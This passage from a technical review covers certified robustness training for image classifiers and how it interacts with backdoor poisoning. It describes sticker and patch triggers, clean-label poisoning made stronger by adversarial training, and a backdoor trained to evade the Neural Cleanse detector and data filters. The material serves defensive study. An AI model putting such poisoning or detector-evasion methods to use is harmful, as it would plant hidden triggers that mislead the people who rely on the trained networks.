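The radius matters much more, and it changes how much IBP the best mixture contains. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used α = 0.01 for CC-IBP at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. For SABR, the small box had 1% of the full radius at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255. Training at the larger radius therefore stays much closer to plain IBP, which may be why the newer methods gain so little there.

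### Learning from a teacher that has no certificates

Networks trained purely on attacks have better standard accuracy than certifiable ones. De Palma's CC-Dist is designed to transfer some of that advantage to a certifiable network by *distillation*, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher has the same seven-layer architecture as the student but uses adversarial training alone.

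The student imitates the teacher's *features*, the activations just before the last affine layer. For feature i, let t_i be the teacher's value on the unaltered image, h_i(x_adv) the student's value on the adversarial image, and l_i and u_i the student's IBP bounds. CC-Dist mixes these values with the same α as CC-IBP:

lower end: a_i = (1 − α)·h_i(x_adv) + α·l_i

upper end: b_i = (1 − α)·h_i(x_adv) + α·u_i

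It then takes the squared distance from t_i to whichever end is further away, and adds the sum over all features to the CC-IBP loss:

L = CC-IBP loss + γ·Σ_i max((a_i − t_i)², (b_i − t_i)²)

De Palma sets γ to 5 divided by the number of features. The added term pulls the student's features towards the teacher's and penalises wide intervals around them, so that the student imitates the teacher without becoming harder to verify. The teacher has to be robust, since teachers with ordinary training gave worse results.

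These are the results, with standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

| Data set and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83%, 63.51% | 81.59%, 64.43% | 88.23%, 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13%, 34.89% | 55.18%, 35.05% | 78.16%, 0.0% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41%, 13.56% | 28.62%, 14.12% | 40.30%, 0.0% |

The student figures are averages over six training runs. The gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is smaller than the variation between runs, so the benefit there is one point of standard accuracy.

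The teachers' certified accuracies come from the first 500 test images, with at most ten minutes of verification for each. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the teachers withstood AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, on 73.26% of the images at 2/255 and 41.62% at 8/255. Both figures are higher than the students', so the teachers' certified accuracies do not mean that they are fragile. The students' advantage is that a verifier can prove their robustness in a reasonable time.

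*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which appeared a few months later, uses the teacher more simply. Its method, AD-CERT, trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities on adversarial images and adds an ordinary IBP loss. On CIFAR-10, it reached 79.21% standard accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is slightly higher than CC-Dist's, and its standard accuracy is lower. When the AD-CERT team retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, it certified only 59.80% of the images at 2/255. They acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap, so the rerun is weak evidence against De Palma's figure, but it suggests that CC-Dist is sensitive to its setup.

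### The cost in accuracy and computing time

Mao and colleagues report that the same kind of seven-layer network, with ordinary training, classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. CC-Dist's standard accuracy is about 10 percentage points lower at 2/255 and about 36 points lower at 8/255. The teacher's is only 13 points lower at 8/255, so most of CC-Dist's loss at that radius comes from making the network verifiable rather than from making it withstand attacks.

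Certified training lowers standard accuracy only slightly on MNIST. Even at a radius of 0.3, MTL-IBP had a standard accuracy of 98.74% in CTBENCH, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, so a change of 0.3 leaves them easy to tell apart.

Training no longer requires very much computation. On a single graphics card, De Palma's runs took from about 5 hours for CIFAR-10 to 4 days for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. Verification can take longer, up to about 12 days for ImageNet, and De Palma concedes that it is too slow to check each new image in real time.

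Kaulen and colleagues question whether such long verification runs are worthwhile. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours in total. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged. They recommend developing networks that are quick to verify instead of raising the time limit to certify a few more images.

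### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each method can produce many networks, depending on its settings, and those with higher certified accuracy usually have lower standard accuracy. Papers normally report one network per method, so a new method may look better only because its inventors tuned it more carefully or chose a different balance between the two accuracies. Mao and colleagues found in CTBENCH that the advantage of recent methods shrinks when older ones are tuned equally carefully.

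Kaulen and colleagues compared the whole range of trade-offs. For each method they searched for the *Pareto front*, the set of networks for which no other network found has a higher value of one accuracy without a lower value of the other. The search tried 300 settings per method on each benchmark, using fast incomplete verifiers, and a complete verifier then checked a selection of the best networks. The table shows one network from each front, alongside the 2018 results and the two distillation methods:

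| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, as reported in 2018 | 70.16% | 50.02% | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| IBP, retuned | 71.40% | 55.54% | 52.59% | 35.09% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.78% | 59.86% | 55.11% | 33.77% |
| SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
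| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At 8/255, CC-Dist certifies only 3 percentage points more than the 2018 network, and plain IBP matches CC-Dist when it is carefully tuned and trained with modern techniques. All four methods that Kaulen's team retuned contributed networks to the combined front at this radius, and the differences between them were modest. The team concludes that progress at large radii has stalled. The 2018 figure also depended on the unpublished adversarial loss. The published method achieved 27%, and CC-Dist improves on that by 8 points, but most of the gain came from training plain IBP better.

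At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP clearly beat plain IBP on both standard and certified accuracy, and Kaulen's team found that earlier papers had understated how well these methods can perform. The retuned SABR network has slightly higher standard accuracy and slightly lower certified accuracy than CC-Dist, so better tuning of a 2022 method achieved about as much as adding a teacher. This casts some doubt on the benefit of distillation, although CC-Dist was not part of the search and might improve with similar tuning.

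Most of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen's team and De Palma both did so to keep their figures comparable with earlier ones. Kaulen's team also repeated the CIFAR-10 search using separate validation images to choose the settings. At 2/255, every method's front was worse than in the original search.

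### What a radius of 8/255 allows

A radius of 8/255 is about 3% of a pixel's range, so a colour value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. A radius of 2/255 is less than 1%. A certificate at 8/255 does not cover changing even one colour value by nine steps. De Palma notes that high certified accuracy at a fixed radius does not in general guarantee robustness to other kinds of change.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations even at the small radius of 8/255, because a different architecture, the *1-Lipschitz* network, does better there. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no class score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If every colour value changes by at most 8/255, each score also changes by at most 8/255, so a margin can shrink by at most 16/255. Any image with a larger margin is therefore certified without a separate verifier.

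The best network of this kind, SortNet, has a standard accuracy of 54.84% and a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is about 5 percentage points higher than CC-Dist's, at almost the same standard accuracy. At 2/255, its standard accuracy is 67.72% and its certified accuracy is 56.94%, both well below those of the best ReLU networks.

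## The view that a test-time guarantee also stops small triggers

A test-time certificate holds even if the network was trained on poisoned data, so a trigger within the certified radius cannot change the prediction. Certified training may therefore stop small triggers, even though it was not designed to defend against backdoors. This reasoning is sound, but many triggers are far larger than the certified radius, and images without a certificate get no protection.

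### Why poisoning cannot invalidate the proof

Let θ = A(D′) be the weights that result from a poisoned training set. Suppose a verifier proves that this network predicts the correct label y throughout the ball of radius ε around x. If ‖δ(x) − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the triggered image δ(x) lies in the ball, so

f(δ(x); A(D′)) = y

The attacker needs this prediction to be t, so the attack fails on x, regardless of how many examples the attacker poisoned or whether the attacker changed their labels. The defender must run a sound verifier on the weights in use, after any fine-tuning. The trigger's size also depends on the image, since a white mark changes a black pixel by 1 and a white pixel not at all.

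If a poisoned network has a verified error of 8% at radius 0.3 on a test set with trusted labels, no trigger within that radius can make it misclassify more than 8% of the test images. The defender has to measure the verified error on the poisoned network, because published figures are for networks trained on clean data.

At test time, the defender sees only the triggered image δ(x), but distance is symmetric, so x also lies in the ball around δ(x). If the trigger has changed the prediction, that ball contains two images with different predictions, and no sound verifier can certify it. A defender who rejects every uncertified prediction will therefore reject every image whose prediction was changed by a trigger within the radius, along with every clean image that the verifier cannot certify.

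In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept this argument for the case of triggers that act as *universal adversarial perturbations*. Such a perturbation is one fixed change that makes a network misclassify most of the images it is added to. In their own attack, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the training loss, and the code creates triggered examples while the network trains. The stored training data stay clean, so a certificate that covers only changes to the data would not apply. A test-time certificate would, because it is a proof about the finished weights.

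They reject the argument for physical and semantic triggers. A physical trigger is a real object in the photographed scene, and it usually changes many pixels by large amounts. A semantic trigger already occurs in some ordinary inputs. For example, one of their backdoors makes a network classify every review containing a certain name as positive. The attacker changes nothing at test time, so there is no nearby clean version of the review for a certificate to protect.

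Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also point out that some small changes should alter the prediction, such as adding a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1. A certificate that let a few pixels change by any amount would wrongly require the network to keep classifying the image as a 1. An ℓ∞ certificate at radius 0.3 avoids this problem because the line changes black pixels by almost 1.

### Why small dirty-label triggers are hard to fit

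Certified training may also make some backdoors harder to plant. The following argument is derived here from the definitions, not taken from a published paper.

If two training images a and b have different labels and ‖a − b‖∞ ≤ 2ε, at most one of them can have a certificate for its own label. Their midpoint, (a + b)/2, is within ε of both, so certificates for both images would require the network to give the midpoint two different labels.

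A dirty-label attacker creates pairs like this by adding a faintly marked copy of a clean five and labelling it 7. Let M be the network's margin for 5 against 7 at the midpoint. The worst-case loss L_spec is then at least ln(1 + exp(−M)) for the clean five and at least ln(1 + exp(M)) for the marked copy. The sum is smallest at M = 0, so

L_spec(clean five) + L_spec(marked copy) ≥ 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386

No choice of weights can bring the loss below this limit. Ordinary training has no such limit and can bring it close to zero on both images.

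The conflict arises for triggers of up to 2ε, twice the size that a certificate covers. The argument does not establish which image the network will misclassify or fail to certify. Clean fives usually outnumber marked ones, so the network will probably learn the clean label, but it could also misclassify the clean five or lose the certificates for both images.

The attacker can avoid the exact pair by replacing the clean five with the marked one instead of adding a marked copy. The nearest remaining five may then be in different handwriting, with some pixels that differ by almost 1. But if the trigger is no larger than ε, the removed five lies in the ball around the marked one, so L_spec still trains the network to read it as a 7. Learning this would tend to make the network misread ordinary fives, which the attacker wants it to read correctly.

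The limit of 1.386 applies to plain IBP training, whose loss covers the whole ball. SABR computes bounds only over a small box inside that ball, and the boxes for a and b don't both have to contain the midpoint.

Clean-label poisoning creates no conflict of this kind, because a marked seven, its clean original and their midpoint can all have the label 7. The network can fit every poisoned example and still have certificates for all of them.

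A clean-label trigger within ε still cannot change the prediction for a certified test image. Training also works against the trigger, because the ε-ball around each clean five contains the same image with the trigger added, and L_spec trains the network to classify that image as a five. Neither protection applies to a trigger larger than ε.

### Triggers outside the ball

The two-input network used earlier to illustrate IBP has a certificate at (0.6, 0.2) for a radius of 0.1. Suppose the attacker applies a patch that sets x₂ to 1.0:

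h₁ = ReLU(0.6 − 1.0) = 0

h₂ = ReLU(0.6 + 1.0 − 0.5) = 1.1

margin = 0 − 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.1 = −0.45

The network now predicts the wrong class. The certificate still holds because the patch moved x₂ by 0.8, eight times the certified radius. Raising x₂ to just above 0.433 would have been enough to change the prediction. This failure occurred without poisoning, so a backdoor attacker would only have to make such failures reliable and direct them to the chosen class.

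A larger radius cannot solve the problem for high-contrast patches. The radius would have to be 1 to cover a pixel's change from black to white, but at a radius of 0.5 the ball around every image already contains the grey image in which each pixel is 0.5. A network with correct certificates for a four and a nine at that radius would have to classify the grey image as both. A network can therefore have correct certificates at a radius of 0.5 or more for images of at most one class.

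Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, tested a small and a large trigger on MNIST, poisoning 20% of the data in each case. The small trigger, a faint pattern, changed pixels by at most 5/255. Certified accuracy dropped sharply before the radius reached 5/255, compared with the same network trained on clean data. The certificates were therefore missing at the radius where the trigger worked, as must happen if the carry-over argument is right. The large trigger, a BadNets patch, changed pixels by up to 255/255. Certified accuracy was no different from that of the clean network, so it did not reveal the backdoor.

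Attackers can also deliberately make a backdoored network more robust. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this to evade Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for an unusually small patch that sends every image to one class. They trained an ImageNet network to resist the patches the detector finds while still responding to their own trigger. The detector then found only a large patch, as it does in clean networks. The backdoor worked 99.94% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9 percentage points. The network's robustness was not proven, but the experiment shows that a network can resist some small changes and still have a working backdoor.

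### Certified errors and missing certificates

Poisoned labels can lead to a certificate for a wrong prediction. Suppose an attacker relabels the training examples around (0.6, 0.2), and training produces the two-input network with its class scores swapped. Its margin of 0.35 now favours the wrong class. The same IBP bound of 0.05 proves that the network predicts this class for every input within 0.1 of that point.

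A test set with trusted labels would reveal the error. For a new input, nobody knows the correct label, and the proof that the prediction is stable remains valid even if the prediction is wrong. Similarly, if the network has learned to respond robustly to a large trigger, an image with that trigger may have a certificate for the attacker's class.

Images without certificates have no guarantee even against tiny triggers. On CIFAR-10, the AD-CERT networks correctly classify about 14% of test images without certifying them at 2/255, and about 18% at 8/255. If the training data is poisoned, the attacker may have influenced which images fall in this group.

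### One trigger for many images

Image-by-image certificates guard against a stronger attacker than the one behind most backdoors, because they allow for a different worst-case change to every image. A trigger is usually the same pattern each time, and a pattern that makes one image harder to classify correctly may make another easier.

The two-input network shows the difference. Image A is (0.6, 0.2), as before. Image B is (0.7, 0.6) and belongs to the other class. At a radius of 0.18, each image has a perturbation that defeats it:

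| Change to (x₁, x₂) | Margin of A | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| (−0.18, +0.18) | −0.01 | 0.30 |
| (+0.18, −0.18) | 0.71 | −0.16 |

An exact verifier that checks the images one at a time can certify neither A nor B. But no single change within the radius defeats both, because defeating A requires 1.5 times the change in x₂ minus 0.5 times the change in x₁ to be at least 0.35, while defeating B requires the same quantity to be −0.2 or less. Any shared trigger within the radius therefore fails on at least half of this tiny batch.

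Zeng and colleagues use this idea on real networks. Let v be the shared perturbation. For every image x_i and every rival class j, they hold the image fixed and compute a linear lower bound on the margin:

margin of x_i + v against j ≥ a_ij·v + b_ij, for every v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

A mixed-integer program then finds the v for which the fewest images have positive lower bounds against every rival class. The share of images that still have them is a proven lower bound on accuracy under any shared perturbation. The number of binary variables depends on the number of images and classes but not on the size of the network, which keeps the problem manageable.

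The figures below are averages over three runs of 100 images each. The CIFAR-10 network and one of the MNIST networks had adversarial training:

| Network and radius | Certified image by image | Certified against a shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Conv-small, 8/255 | 52.33% | 63.33% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer, 8/255 | 40.67% | 52.00% |
| MNIST, Conv-big, 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer, adversarial training, 32/255 | 54.33% | 67.00% |
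| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B, adversarial training, 3/255 | 28.67% | 33.00% |

The method proved substantially more in most of these cases, but not for Conv-big, probably because the linear bounds were already too loose. Its result is also less specific than a set of individual certificates. A figure of 52% means that every shared perturbation leaves at least 52 of the 100 images correctly classified, but which images these are can change with the perturbation, so a user cannot tell whether a particular image is safe.

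To extend the result from a batch of n images to all images from the same source, Zeng and colleagues subtract an allowance t, the solution of

(1 + 4t)·ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n)·ln(1/ξ)

where ξ is the accepted chance of error. For ξ = 0.1, the allowance is about 11.5 percentage points with 100 images and 3.5 points with 1,000. Using 1,000 MNIST images at a radius of 6/255, they concluded with at least 90% confidence that accuracy stays above 84.73% under any shared perturbation.

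IBP training made these proofs much easier. At 16/255, the method certified 95.66% for an IBP-trained network, 30.67% for one trained on PGD examples and 0.33% for an undefended one. The team labels these results CIFAR-10, but all the networks had about 99% clean accuracy, so the data were probably MNIST. Three universal attacks lowered the undefended network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so at this radius IBP training mainly improved what could be proved. At 80/255, the strongest attack lowered accuracy by about 73 points for the undefended network and about one point for the IBP network. Zeng and colleagues still certified 40.67% for the IBP network, but nothing for the others.

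*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) introduced CITRUS, a method that trains a network directly against shared perturbations. For each image in a training batch, CITRUS finds an adversarial perturbation, adds it to the other images and applies the IBP loss to a small box around each result. It does not add an image's own perturbation to that image, which would constrain the network most and matters only if the attacker can tailor the change to each image.

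On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CITRUS reached a standard accuracy of 63.12%, compared with 52.38% for SABR. Its certified accuracy against shared perturbations, computed for five images at a time, was 39.88%, slightly below SABR's 41.57%. Xu and Singh warn that this weaker threat model could give users a false sense of security if an attacker can tailor perturbations to single images. That model fits a backdoor with one fixed pattern, but not one whose trigger varies with the image.

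The methods of Zeng's team and of Xu and Singh prove robustness for one trained network. *RAB* (2020), by Weber and colleagues, gives a guarantee for triggers of limited size that also covers training on the backdoored data.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates become trivial for large triggers, so they use certification to detect backdoors instead. They train ten networks adversarially on the suspect data, feed them 100 images of random noise and compute a certified rate for each class. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets patches, only the attacker's target class had a high rate, and that rate matched the share of poisoned data. They think adversarial training makes the networks rely on the trigger because the trigger is easier to learn than the natural features. If so, adversarial training made the backdoor detectable by strengthening it.

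### A guarantee for strong backdoors

CBD, the certified detector of Xiang and colleagues, relies on the fact that an effective trigger usually still works when noise is added to the image. If the trigger is also small, the triggered image is close to the clean one, so the network will sometimes assign noisy copies of the clean image to the target class.

To measure this, CBD takes one correctly classified image from each class and adds random Gaussian noise to it 1,024 times. It records how often the network predicts each class, averages these frequencies over the images and keeps the largest average. In a clean network with ten classes and moderate noise, this number should be close to 0.1. A backdoor raises it because the network predicts the target class more often for noisy images from every class.

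The defender also trains up to 100 *shadow networks* on a small set of clean data and calculates the same number for each. The defender uses these numbers to set a threshold S, and CBD raises an alarm if the suspect network's number exceeds it. Xiang and colleagues prove a probabilistic limit on false alarms, assuming that well-trained clean networks tend to have lower numbers than the shadow networks.

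The detection guarantee depends on the trigger's size and reliability. Let Δ be its largest size on the sampled images in the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Let π be the lowest probability, over those images, that the network still predicts the target class when noise of standard deviation σ is added to the triggered image. Shifting the centre of the noise from the triggered image to the clean one can lower this probability only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Detection is certain if that value is still above S, which means

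Δ < σ·(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(S))

With σ = 1 and S = 0.3, for instance, a trigger that withstands noise 95% of the time is sure to raise an alarm if its size is below 2.17. At 70% reliability, the limit falls to 1.05. The defender knows neither Δ nor π for a hidden trigger, so the absence of an alarm rules out only backdoors that satisfy the inequality, and the network may still contain others.

Xiang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored networks for each kind of trigger on German traffic signs (GTSRB), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the share that CBD detected, followed by the share for which detection was guaranteed, at the most sensitive of three settings:

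| Trigger | GTSRB | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, as in BadNets | 90%, 15% | 95%, 65% | 75%, 25% |
| Faint chessboard pattern | 95%, 85% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Blended noise | 95%, 35% | 90%, 80% | 60%, 40% |
| False alarms on clean networks | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Xiang and colleagues claim that certified robustness and certified detection cover opposite ends of the range of attack strength, and they hope the two together will eventually cover every attack.

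This is reasonable if strength means how reliably the trigger works, but both guarantees cover small triggers more easily. The chessboard patterns changed pixels by at most 3/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and 6/255 on GTSRB, so they would also fit inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The patches are outside any useful ℓ∞ ball, and CBD guaranteed detection for only 15% of them on GTSRB. Xiang and colleagues attribute this low rate to the patches' large size.

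CBD also cannot detect WaNet, an attack with a subtle trigger that differs from image to image. Xiang and colleagues reply that WaNet is fragile. When they took a majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies of each input, the attack's success rate dropped quickly, with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

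## The view that robust training makes backdoors easier to plant

A certificate gives no protection against a trigger larger than its radius. Weng and colleagues also claim that training a network to resist small perturbations makes it more likely to learn a large trigger. In their experiments, a small sticker rarely fooled ordinary networks on MNIST and ImageNet, but it fooled adversarially trained networks on about two thirds of the images. IBP training had a similar effect on MNIST. The certificates remain valid, but a defender who trains for them may be more exposed to backdoors than one who trains normally.

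### A weak attack that adversarial training strengthened

Weng and colleagues used a clean-label attack that put a sticker in the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen training images from the target class. The sticker was 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 pixels on ImageNet. They call the attack weak because it does nothing to make the trigger easier to learn, whereas the leading clean-label attacks of the time used a second network to do so.

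They then trained two networks of the same design on the poisoned data, one normally and one on adversarial examples. PGD produced these examples at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two data sets. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary training first and for adversarial training second:

| Data set | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
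| MNIST | 99.1%, 98.8% | 0%, 93.4% | 17.2%, 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0%, 79.3% | 0%, 48.9% | 64.1%, 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4%, 55.5% | 0.1%, 18.4% | 3.9%, 65.4% |

The paper reports a poisoning rate of 5% of the training examples. All the poisoned images come from one class, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 a class is about a tenth of the data, so the attacker marks about half of the class. On ImageNet, where a class is about 0.1% of the data, the attacker also marks half of the class, or about 0.05% of all the images. One conference reviewer of the paper by Weng and colleagues considered it unrealistic for an attacker to control half of a class.

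The effect does not depend on such heavy poisoning. The next table shows the attack success rate for several weaker or less visible attacks, again with ordinary training first and adversarial training second:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a tenth of the target class | 8.4%, 52.6% | 15.2%, 88.9% | 0.6%, 20.8% |
| Smallest sticker (1 × 1, or 7 × 7 on ImageNet) | 12.2%, 57.0% | 31.1%, 69.8% | 3.7%, 18.2% |
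| Sticker in a random corner | 4.6%, 59.9% | 31.4%, 95.1% | 3.4%, 63.5% |
| Watermark | 17.7%, 84.9% | 84.2%, 90.9% | 13.4%, 46.8% |
| Blue channel set to zero in one region | not applicable | 33.5%, 72.4% | 1.1%, 16.4% |

Adversarial training made every one of these attacks more successful. On MNIST, marking a single pixel was enough to redirect 57% of the images.

How much adversarial training raises the backdoor attack's success rate depends on the kind of adversarial training. In supplementary experiments by Weng and colleagues, halving the PGD radius on MNIST to 0.15 lowered the success rate from 67.2% to 37.7%. Replacing PGD with a single-step attack during training lowered the rate on ImageNet from 65.4% to 18.8%, still well above the 3.9% for ordinary training. Measuring perturbations by the ℓ2 norm made little difference, with success rates of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and 54.1% on ImageNet.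 Networks with twice as many filters per layer also showed the increase.

### The same attack on networks trained with IBP

Weng and colleagues also trained networks with IBP, using the architecture and settings of Gowal and colleagues. They left out ImageNet because IBP did not scale to it or to the deep networks they had used elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, the sticker already worked almost every time on the ordinary network at a poisoning rate of 5%, so they repeated the test at 0.5%:

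| Data set, poisoning rate | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5% | ordinary | 99.4% | none | 0% | 36.3% |
| MNIST, 5% | IBP | 97.5% | 84.1% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | ordinary | 87.9% | none | 0% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | IBP | 47.7% | 24.0% | 35.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | ordinary | 88.7% | none | 0% | 81.8% |
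| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | IBP | 50.8% | 25.8% | 35.7% | 100% |

The MNIST result is the most informative because IBP training lowered standard accuracy by only 2 percentage points, while the attack success rate rose by 56 points.

The poisoned MNIST network could be certified on almost as many images as a clean one. On clean MNIST data at a radius of 0.4, Gowal and colleagues had a verified error of 14.88%, or a certified accuracy of about 85%, while the poisoned network reached 84.1%. A defender who measured certified accuracy on clean test images would therefore have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. Zeng's team found the same for a network with a BadNets patch. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned networks could be certified on 24% and 25.8% of the images. Gowal and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of about 32% on clean data at 8/255, probably the radius used in the test of the poisoned networks,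 but Zhang's team reported about 27% without an additional adversarial loss, so it is unclear how much the poisoning reduced certified accuracy.

### Why the certificates are still true

On MNIST, the network had certificates for 84.1% of the test images, but the sticker still fooled it on 92.4% of the images from other classes. The certificates didn't rule this out because they cover only changes of up to 0.4 per pixel.

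The paper shows the stickers as pictures and does not list their pixel values, but the results themselves imply that the MNIST sticker exceeds the radius. Only 15.9% of the test images lack a certificate. Images outside the target class make up about 90% of the test set, so at most about 18% of them can lack one:

15.9% / 0.9 ≈ 17.7%

If the sticker changed no pixel by more than 0.4, it could alter the prediction only for images without a certificate, so its success rate could not exceed about 18%. The actual rate was 92.4%, so roughly three quarters of the images outside the target class must have had a valid certificate and still been misclassified with the sticker on. The sticker must change at least one pixel by more than 0.4 on each of those images.

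The corners of MNIST images are nearly always black, so a white sticker pixel there would change the image by 1.0, two and a half times the radius.

One reviewer objected to the warning by Weng and colleagues about a "false sense of security". The inventors of defences against adversarial examples never claimed to stop backdoors, the reviewer argued, so the experiment tests the defences under a threat model they were not designed for. This is a fair point about the defences, but Weng and colleagues are concerned with networks that learn from publicly collected data and then receive inputs from strangers, and such networks face both attacks.

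The size of the sticker explains why the certificates did not stop the attack, but not why the attack worked so much better after IBP training than after ordinary training.

### Robust features as the cause

Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the features that each kind of training favours. An ordinary network can use *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Robust training makes these useless, so the network has to rely on strong, stable features. A trigger is such a feature, one that the attacker has paired with the target class.

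An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose 100 faint pixels are each 0.05 above a neutral value in images of the target class and 0.05 below it in other images. Half of the target-class images also have a sticker pixel with the value 1, which is 0 everywhere else. A network adds these values to judge whether an image belongs to the target class:

| Evidence for the target class | No perturbation | Worst case at radius 0.1 |
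|---|---|---|
| 100 faint pixels | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 100 × (0.05 − 0.1) = −5 |
| Sticker pixel | 1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

Without perturbations, the faint pixels provide five times as much evidence as the sticker. If the attacker puts the sticker on an image from another class, the sum is −5 + 1 = −4, and the network still classifies the image correctly. Under the worst perturbation, the faint pixels point to the wrong class, while the sticker keeps 90% of its value. Robust training therefore moves weight from the faint pixels to the sticker. Real images also have strong natural features, such as pen strokes, so a real network would not depend on the sticker alone.

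The same reasoning applies to IBP, which trains on a bound for the whole ball. Relying on the sticker adds little to the training loss, because the network can respond to it strongly without changing its prediction anywhere in the ball. Clean-label poisoning also avoids a problem that makes small dirty-label triggers hard to fit, which is that points midway between a clean image and its triggered copy would need two different labels.

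Little direct evidence supports this explanation. Weng and colleagues computed *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each pixel influences the prediction, for a clean and a poisoned ImageNet image. The adversarially trained network's map followed the visible objects more closely than the ordinary network's did. After seeing their reply, a reviewer of the paper still found the explanation too weak because it rested on an example image, and asked for a more formal analysis.

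The summary of the reviews of Weng and colleagues' paper proposed the narrower claim that robust networks use different features and so pick up triggers that are consistent with the class. This fits the experiments better than a general conflict between two kinds of robustness, because all the increases in attack success came from clean-label attacks. Dirty-label stickers had similar success rates under both kinds of training, but they already worked on 98% to 100% of images after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which left hardly any room for an increase.

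### Results that the explanation does not fit easily

The trigger that sets the blue channel to zero is hard to reconcile with the explanation that robust training favours features people can see. Weng and colleagues describe this trigger as a non-robust, pixel-level feature that people would hardly notice, so under that explanation robust training should have made it less effective. Instead, its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%.

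One possible answer is that a trigger can be hard for a person to see and still be large in the ℓ∞ norm. For example, removing the blue from a pixel can change its blue value from 120 to 0, which is 15 times the radius of 8/255 used in adversarial training. PGD cannot undo a change of that size, so the trigger remains useful during training. On this reading, adversarial training favours features that survive its perturbations, whether or not people can see them. The experiments do not test this directly.

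The attack success rate also does not follow adversarial accuracy closely. Weng and colleagues tried *feature denoising*, which adds layers that smooth a network's internal activations. On CIFAR-10, these layers alone gave no adversarial accuracy, but the attack success rate rose from 64.1% to 99.6%. On MNIST, denoising combined with adversarial training gave an adversarial accuracy of 90.6%, but the attack succeeded on only 20.8% of images, close to the 17.2% for an ordinary network.

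A penalty on the network's input gradients, which makes its scores change more slowly as the image changes, gave a similar result on CIFAR-10. With the weakest penalty, the attack success rate rose from 45.3% to 80.2%, although adversarial accuracy was only 0.7%. With the strongest, the attack success rate was 99.3% and adversarial accuracy was 13.2%. The network therefore became much more vulnerable to the sticker even when the penalty was too weak to make it usefully robust. This suggests that the smoothing itself contributes to this vulnerability, perhaps because even a weak penalty suppresses fine detail in the image.

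### What happens to backdoor defences

If robust training strengthens a backdoor, it could also change how hard the backdoor is to remove. Weng and colleagues tested two filters that remove suspicious training images and one method that repairs a trained network.

Both filters first train a network on the suspect data and record its hidden activations for each image labelled as the target class. *Spectral signatures* removes the images whose activations lie furthest from the average. *Activation clustering* sorts the activations into two groups and removes one of them. Weng's team helped the filters by supplying the target class to the first and having the second remove the group with more poisoned images.

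They measured the share of removed images that were actually poisoned. These are the CIFAR-10 results for the clean-label sticker and adversarial training, compared with the share that random removal from the target class would give:

| Poisoned share of all training data | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10.6% | 9.6% | 10% |
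| 0.5% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5% |

The last column follows from the size of the target class, since poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 means poisoning half of one class. Neither filter did better than random removal. At the 5% rate, the attack still succeeded on more than 97% of images after filtering.

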